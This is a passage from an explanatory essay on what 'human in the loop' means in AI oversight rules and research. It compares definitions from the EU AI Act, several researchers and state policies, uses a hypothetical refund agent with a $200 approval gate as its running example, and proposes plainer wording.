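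Lawmakers can also avoid the problem by not exempting a system from the rules just because a human is involved. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that, under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class just because a person oversees it. Oversight doesn't change what the system is for. It may still support the case for an exemption, for example if the system only does a narrow procedural task. Hiring the clerk wouldn't by itself take a lender's system out of the high-risk class, so the lender would have less reason to hire someone only to click.

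### Whether people can do what the rules expect

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known critique of these rules. Green examined 41 policies and found three approaches: banning or restricting solely automated decisions, stressing that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and requiring human input to be "meaningful". All three assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which Green calls "an uninterrogated assumption" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues). Green argues that the evidence mostly suggests they can't. The policies then do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who signs off on its output as a safeguard, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

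Green argues that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public should then be able to examine and approve that justification before the system starts. This proposal shifts the burden from the official to the agency, but doesn't call for removing the official.

The largest body of evidence is in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, this places the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores. The combination did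 better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations.

The average conceals large differences:

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Tasks that involve deciding | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
| When people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| When the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, because few of the experiments tested them. The last two rows matter more for oversight. People seem to have been fairly good at deciding when to trust a system weaker than themselves, and poor at it when the system was stronger. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The results don't quite support this, because each combination is compared with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, not with an earlier combination. If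 an AI system is right 95% of the time, a person 80% and the pair 91%, the pair does worse than the AI but still makes fewer than half the person's mistakes.

The study is strong evidence that adding a person does not automatically improve decisions. In more than 95% of the systems tested, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results apply quite directly to people in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, but less so to overseers who step in only occasionally. An overseer who slightly worsens a thousand ordinary decisions but stops one catastrophe may also be worth having, and most of these experiments were not designed to detect that benefit. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's AI agents.

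A newer experiment tested whether people catch discriminatory advice from AI, one of the jobs lawmakers most often give to overseers. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received fair recommendations and others discriminatory ones. They were about as likely to follow discriminatory advice as fair advice. Yan's test of approvals for an AI assistant supports a similar conclusion.

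Article 14 addresses this problem by making overseers aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that this is enough. The duty falls mainly on providers, although the causes of the bias include the workplace where the system is used. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't give the lender's clerk more than 36 seconds per file. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the warning exists much more easily than whether the clerk kept it in mind.

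### The case for flexible wording

Lawmakers may have good reasons for using terms such as "appropriate". A gun that defends a ship against missiles has seconds to react, while a lender can take a day. Requiring a person to approve every action would make the gun useless, but requiring only a stop button would let the lender's system refuse thousands of people before anyone checked its decisions. The US government argued at the United Nations in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. Article 14 similarly ties oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

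Flexible wording also lasts longer. A law written in 2020 that assumed a person would approve each recommendation would have suited a diagnostic program, but not an agent that makes 4,000 tool calls a day. Singapore could add its checkpoints for agents in 2026 partly because they are guidance, which is easier to replace than a statute. In Europe, technical standards may provide some of this flexibility, because a committee can revise a standard without amending the Act. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a draft European standard that would supply terms and requirements for human oversight.

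The risk is that whoever has to comply also decides what is appropriate. Wojdyło accepts that a low-risk system may need only occasional checks, but warns companies against using "appropriate" to justify leaving out a safeguard. If a system is too fast for anybody to oversee, Wojdyło would rather slow it down than relax the requirement. That could be expensive, and for some infrastructure a slower system might be dangerous.

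Much of the flexibility lawmakers want concerns how closely and how often a person looks, and with what training. A law can separately specify whether an action must wait for a person's consent, and can do so for one kind of system without doing so for all. The EU did this for remote biometric identification. Outside the exempted fields, a company that gets a match at 6 p.m., after its two reviewers have gone home, has to wait until they come back before acting on it.

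## Proposals for clearer wording

A rule can require a person's approval without using the phrase "human in the loop", as the EU's rule on biometric matches does. Several researchers want other writing about AI to be as specific, but they disagree about what the phrase should mean and whether to keep using it.

### Keeping the loop for learning

Wilson and colleagues would keep the phrase for systems that learn from people's feedback and avoid it for deployed systems that make decisions. They think a loop needs a return path. One of their earliest examples is a 1978 drawing of how people control underwater robots. Sensors report to a computer, the computer moves the robot, and a person further along the circuit can monitor, operate or reprogram the robot.

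This is a control loop because instructions go back to the robot, whereas a person in an information loop only finds out what is happening. Someone can be in one without the other. After an hour on autopilot, a pilot may still have full use of the controls but no longer know what the aircraft is doing. A company can truthfully describe a person in either loop as "in the loop", and customers will probably assume that the person has control.

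Wilson and colleagues call misleading use of the phrase "human in the loop" a form of "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Humanwashing means choosing words that flatter a system and leave out its drawbacks, and they accuse both vendors and commentators of it. Business researchers had already used the word for marketing that makes robots look harmless and humanlike. Wilson and colleagues consider a claim that a running decision system has a human in the loop likely to be humanwashing if the human has no evident effect.

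That is a good reason for suspicion, but not proof, because a careful employee may have had nothing to reject. A bigger problem is that this proposal keeps the phrase for the use that fits the engineering best but protects customers least. A vendor whose staff only labelled 5,000 cases could use the phrase correctly, while a vendor with a working approval gate could not. It is also unclear what to call an employee whose approvals both release payments and train the next model.

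### Who makes the decision

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, call a system "human in the loop" if the software controls the decision and "AI in the loop" if a person does. In one of their human-in-the-loop examples, people correct the recommendations of a video service, but the software decides what to show. In an AI-in-the-loop example, a doctor is about to prescribe oral steroids for a knee injury, and the software displays a warning that the patient has diabetes. The doctor can change the prescription or reply that relieving the pain matters more, and could treat the patient without the software. They think that many systems described as human in the loop are really AI in the loop.

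The distinction affects how developers should test a system. For the video service, they can measure how accurate the recommendations are. For the doctor's software, they also need to measure what happens to patients, because accurate warnings do little good if doctors ignore or misunderstand them. The risks also differ. Developers of the video service have to decide which advisers to trust, since somebody could submit bad corrections on purpose. The doctor's software has to explain its advice well enough for the doctor to judge it.

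It isn't always clear who controls the decision. Natarajan and colleagues classify investment advice as AI in the loop because a human adviser chooses the final strategy. They classify fraud detection as human in the loop, although they say the AI flags suspicious transactions and "humans confirm". If a bank blocks a card only after an employee confirms the fraud, the employee seems to control the decision as much as the investment adviser does.

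Part of their answer is that the two kinds of system are usually nested. Software can lead the well-defined task of checking whether two drugs interact, but that check is part of a general diagnosis, which a doctor should lead. The label therefore depends on how much of the work one looks at.

Cheng and Cheng apply the distinction to AI agents. Suppose the refund agent at first only made recommendations, and staff decided all 1,000 requests a day. In this vocabulary, that was AI in the loop. When the shop let the agent handle 940 of the requests alone, the system became human in the loop. The term would therefore start to apply when people gave up 94% of the decisions, which is nearly the opposite of what a buyer would expect.

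"AI in the loop" already has a competing meaning. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) chooses between that term and "human in the loop" by who does most of the work. If AI does most of it and a person validates the result, the system has a human in the loop. Software that drafts several treatment plans for a doctor, who picks one and adjusts it, would probably count as human in the loop by this standard, but Natarajan and colleagues classify it as AI in the loop. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) lists another name for software that advises a human decision-maker, "machine/algorithm-in-the-loop".

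### Rating participation

Anderson and Fort would rather rate how much people take part in making a technology than describe where they stand in relation to a loop. Their scale gives each group of people three scores from 1 to 3:

- **Inclusion:** the developers treat the person as replaceable by anyone (1), as experienced in several activities (2), or as somebody whose unique skills shape the technology (3).
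- **Guidance:** the developers merely register what the person does (1), act on the person's suggestions (2), or have the person design complex parts with others (3).
- **Persistence:** the person makes a brief contribution (1), contributes until the project reaches its goals (2), or contributes to later projects too (3).

Online workers who label data for small payments score between 1-1-1 and 1-1-3, while the developers who employ them can score 3-3-3. Someone sitting in a self-driving car, ready to press a red stop button, scores 1-1-2 or 1-1-3. Anderson and Fort defend this low score by arguing that this person had no part in designing the system and so isn't "really" in command. Remote assistants whose suggestions the car follows score higher, at 2-2-2 or 2-2-3.

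The scale is useful for asking whether the people who do the work have any say in it, which the loop terms don't cover. But it can't replace those terms, because it doesn't measure who can prevent harm. A data labeller and the person at the stop button can both score 1-1-2, even though only the person at the button can step in to protect a pedestrian. Anderson and Fort consider the exact numbers less important than the thinking that goes into them.

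### Society in the loop

Rahwan keeps the phrase but thinks one expert's supervision isn't always enough. In his account, a human in the loop makes sure a system serves goals nobody disputes, such as landing a plane safely. Other systems affect people whose interests conflict. For example, a self-driving car can be programmed to protect its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, and an operator who watches the car has no special right to decide how much risk each group should bear.

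Rahwan wants society to settle such trade-offs, including who benefits and who is made worse off, and then to check that the system complies. He calls this "society in the loop" and describes it as human in the loop plus a social contract, the agreement by which people accept common rules and a government that enforces them. To find out what the public expects, he and his co-authors built an online survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, which had collected over 30 million decisions by 2017.

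The refund agent raises a small version of this problem. Suppose a stricter setting would stop five more false claims a day but wrongly refuse 15 more honest customers. The employee at the approval gate can judge a single claim, but that doesn't settle whether the trade-off is fair. A public survey about one shop's refunds would be excessive, and Rahwan intends his idea for systems with broad effects on society. His proposal doesn't make "human in the loop" any clearer, because it is about who should set the rules rather than who approves a particular payment, such as one for $350.

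*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) widens the phrase further, to cover requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance. This is a good checklist of when to involve people, but it would be too broad as a definition because people help design almost every product.

### One refund agent, eight answers

The refund agent handles 940 requests a day alone and waits for an employee's approval on the 60 above $200. Whether it has a human in the loop depends on whose definition one uses:

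| Definition or proposal | Does the refund agent have a human in the loop? |
|---|---|
| Baum and Laux | Yes for the 60 large refunds, no for the rest |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Yes for the whole system, because the agent drives the decisions |
| European expert group | Apparently not, because nobody can intervene in the small refunds |
| Wilson and colleagues | Better to avoid the phrase, except for the agent's training |
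| Anderson and Fort | No yes-or-no answer, but the approver might score 1-1-2 |
| Rahwan | Yes, but society isn't in the loop |
| *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* | Yes, but the loop should also include design and governance |
| Stryker, for IBM | Yes, even without the approval gate |

The expert group's answer would change if an employee could stop any refund, however small, before the money went out, because its definition, as given in *Human Agency and Oversight*, requires only "the capability" to intervene in every decision cycle. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) omits the word "capability" from its definition. Read literally, that version would require the employee to intervene 1,000 times a day.

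Even people who answer "yes" may do so for opposite reasons. By Baum and Laux's definition, the large refunds have a human in the loop because they can't be paid without the employee. By Natarajan and colleagues' definition, the system has a human in the loop because the agent is in charge and only consults people. If the shop raised its limit from $200 to $500, fewer refunds would meet Baum and Laux's definition, but the system would fit Natarajan and colleagues' definition even better.

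### Where the proposals conflict

The definitions based on necessity and on control can disagree in both directions about whether a human is in the loop. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who sees a program's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend and then decides on parole. They call the judge a human in the loop because there is no decision without the judge. By Natarajan and colleagues' definition, this is AI in the loop because the judge is in control. Someone who corrects a video service's recommendations is in the loop by Natarajan and colleagues' definition but at most on the loop by Baum and Laux's, because the service keeps recommending videos without that person.

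Wilson and colleagues would use the phrase for training and avoid it for deployed decision systems. Baum and Laux use it only for systems in operation. If some vendors followed one proposal and some the other, a buyer who read "human in the loop" would still have to find out which meaning the vendor intended.

Wilson and colleagues also object to reversing the phrase, so that computers are in the loop and people are at the centre, as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and others have suggested. Wilson and colleagues argue that this strengthens the idea that decisions go round in a loop, and reduces the many ways people and machines can work together to a single dimension. They find Natarajan and colleagues' underlying distinction useful, but worry that "collaboration" makes software sound human.

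Baum and Laux's terms are the most precise of these for an approval gate, but they deliberately cover only people who act on the running system. Under these terms, the staff who labelled the refund agent's cases and the employees who played customers in the simulation are neither in nor on a loop. Annotators and simulation participants still need a name for what they do, and many of them will keep using "human in the loop".

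The simplest way to make the wording clearer is to name the loop first. Writers can then use "in" and "on" with Baum and Laux's meanings for the operating loop, and describe the training and test loops separately. Inventing more positions is unlikely to help, since Anderson and Fort found writers who already put the human outside, above, over and under the loop, as well as "in", "on" and "out of" it.

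### A plain sentence

Writers can avoid most of this dispute by stating the facts that the labels are supposed to summarise. A short form is enough:

> In the [training, test or operating] loop, [who] [does what] for [what share of cases] [before or after] [the effect]. Without them, [what happens].

For the refund agent's approval gate, this gives:

> In the operating loop, a shop employee approves or rejects every refund above $200, about 6% of requests, before the money is sent. If the employee doesn't answer, the refund stays on hold. The agent handles all other requests without approval.

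The last sentence isn't strictly necessary, but a vendor has an obvious reason to leave it out. The share also needs a unit, because the same gate covers about 36% of the money.

The staff who labelled data get a different description:

> In the training loop, staff labelled 5,000 past cases before the agent went into use. The agent now runs without any staff review of its decisions.

A reader doesn't need to know anyone's definition of "human in the loop" to see that these employees can't stop a payment.

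### Rewriting IBM and Oregon

Stryker's definition for IBM requires only that people are involved "at some point in the AI workflow". A general definition can't give a share of cases or a default, because these vary between products. It can separate the loops and tell readers what to ask for:

"Human in the loop" can mean three things. In the training loop, people label examples or compare answers so that a model learns from them, but they don't approve what it does later. In the test loop, people take part in a simulated trial before a system goes into use. In the operating loop, people approve or stop some or all of a running system's actions before they take effect. A claim about a product should name the loop, the share of actions that people review and what happens if nobody responds.

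This is nearly twice as long as the original, but a shop manager who looked up the phrase would learn that labelling doesn't let anyone override the agent.

The policy example comes from guidance on generative AI by the State of Oregon. Before anyone distributes AI output or acts on it, a qualified person must vet it, and that person's seniority must match the importance of the content. The output must also "follow the human-in-the-loop (HITL) model" for accuracy and for legal, regulatory and ethical compliance. The vetting requirement is clear. The other one, taken alone, could refer to labelling, feedback or approval. The two requirements could become one:

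> In the operating loop, a qualified and sufficiently senior employee must check all AI output for accuracy and for legal, regulatory and ethical compliance, and must approve it before anyone distributes it, acts on it or otherwise uses it.

This version assumes that Oregon meant approval, as the vetting requirement suggests. If the state meant something more, such as sending corrections back to the developer, it would need to add a sentence.

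### Labels and laws

Where there is no room for three sentences, as on a button or in a table heading, a short description can be used and the details can go on another page. "Staff approve refunds over $200" is only one word longer than "human in the loop". Oregon now divides its material in roughly this way. The State of Oregon's AI policy (2026) sets out the general principle that agencies must intentionally build human oversight into their adoption of AI. The state's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires agencies to identify risks and human review requirements in more detail for uses flagged as higher-risk.

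Lawmakers can't know the right share or threshold for every system, but a statute can require each organisation to write down its own. The State of Oklahoma does this in its standard for AI agents. Each agent has an "action authority envelope", which lists the types of action it may take, its thresholds, the data it can use and the actions that need additional approval first. The designated approver doesn't have to approve every action unless the law, a policy, the agent's risk classification or its approved limits require it. An agency could use these terms to describe an arrangement like the shop's $200 gate without using the phrase "human in the loop".

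### Precise words and careless clicks

A more serious objection is that people can comply with precise wording in name only. An employee who clicks through 60 refunds in a minute still "approves or rejects every refund above $200". Oregon's form is meant to prevent this by requiring that the reviewer can honestly say "I am responsible for this" before releasing the output. That may encourage a conscientious reviewer to look again, but a tired reviewer could say it without doing so.

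Better wording can include evidence, though it can't solve this problem. The shop could add a sentence such as "In October, the employee rejected seven of ten planted false claims." This is the kind of evidence Wilson and colleagues want when they ask what effect the human has. The sentence would need a date, because the staff and the agent change.

Precise wording also makes a false claim easier to expose. An auditor can search the payment records for refunds above $200 that went out without approval, and a single one would disprove the shop's sentence. The claim "our agent has a human in the loop" would be much harder to disprove.

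### Old uses will survive

No proposal is likely to remove the established technical meanings. The fields that IEEE lists all have manuals, software and job titles containing the phrase. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* notes that people use the phrase broadly but often mean interactive training. Anderson and Fort would prefer other words for ethics, but they don't criticise the phrase's practical use inside a field such as robotics. They do suspect that engineers often use it inconsistently there too.

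Specialists have little reason to change what they say to one another. A team that runs flight simulations knows that its human in the loop is a pilot in a simulator. The phrase becomes confusing when it reaches a customer or an official who doesn't know the team, so the extra words are worth adding there. The refund agent's developers can keep writing "HITL trial" in their lab notes, as long as they state on the product page that 20 employees played customers before launch and have no part in approving refunds today.
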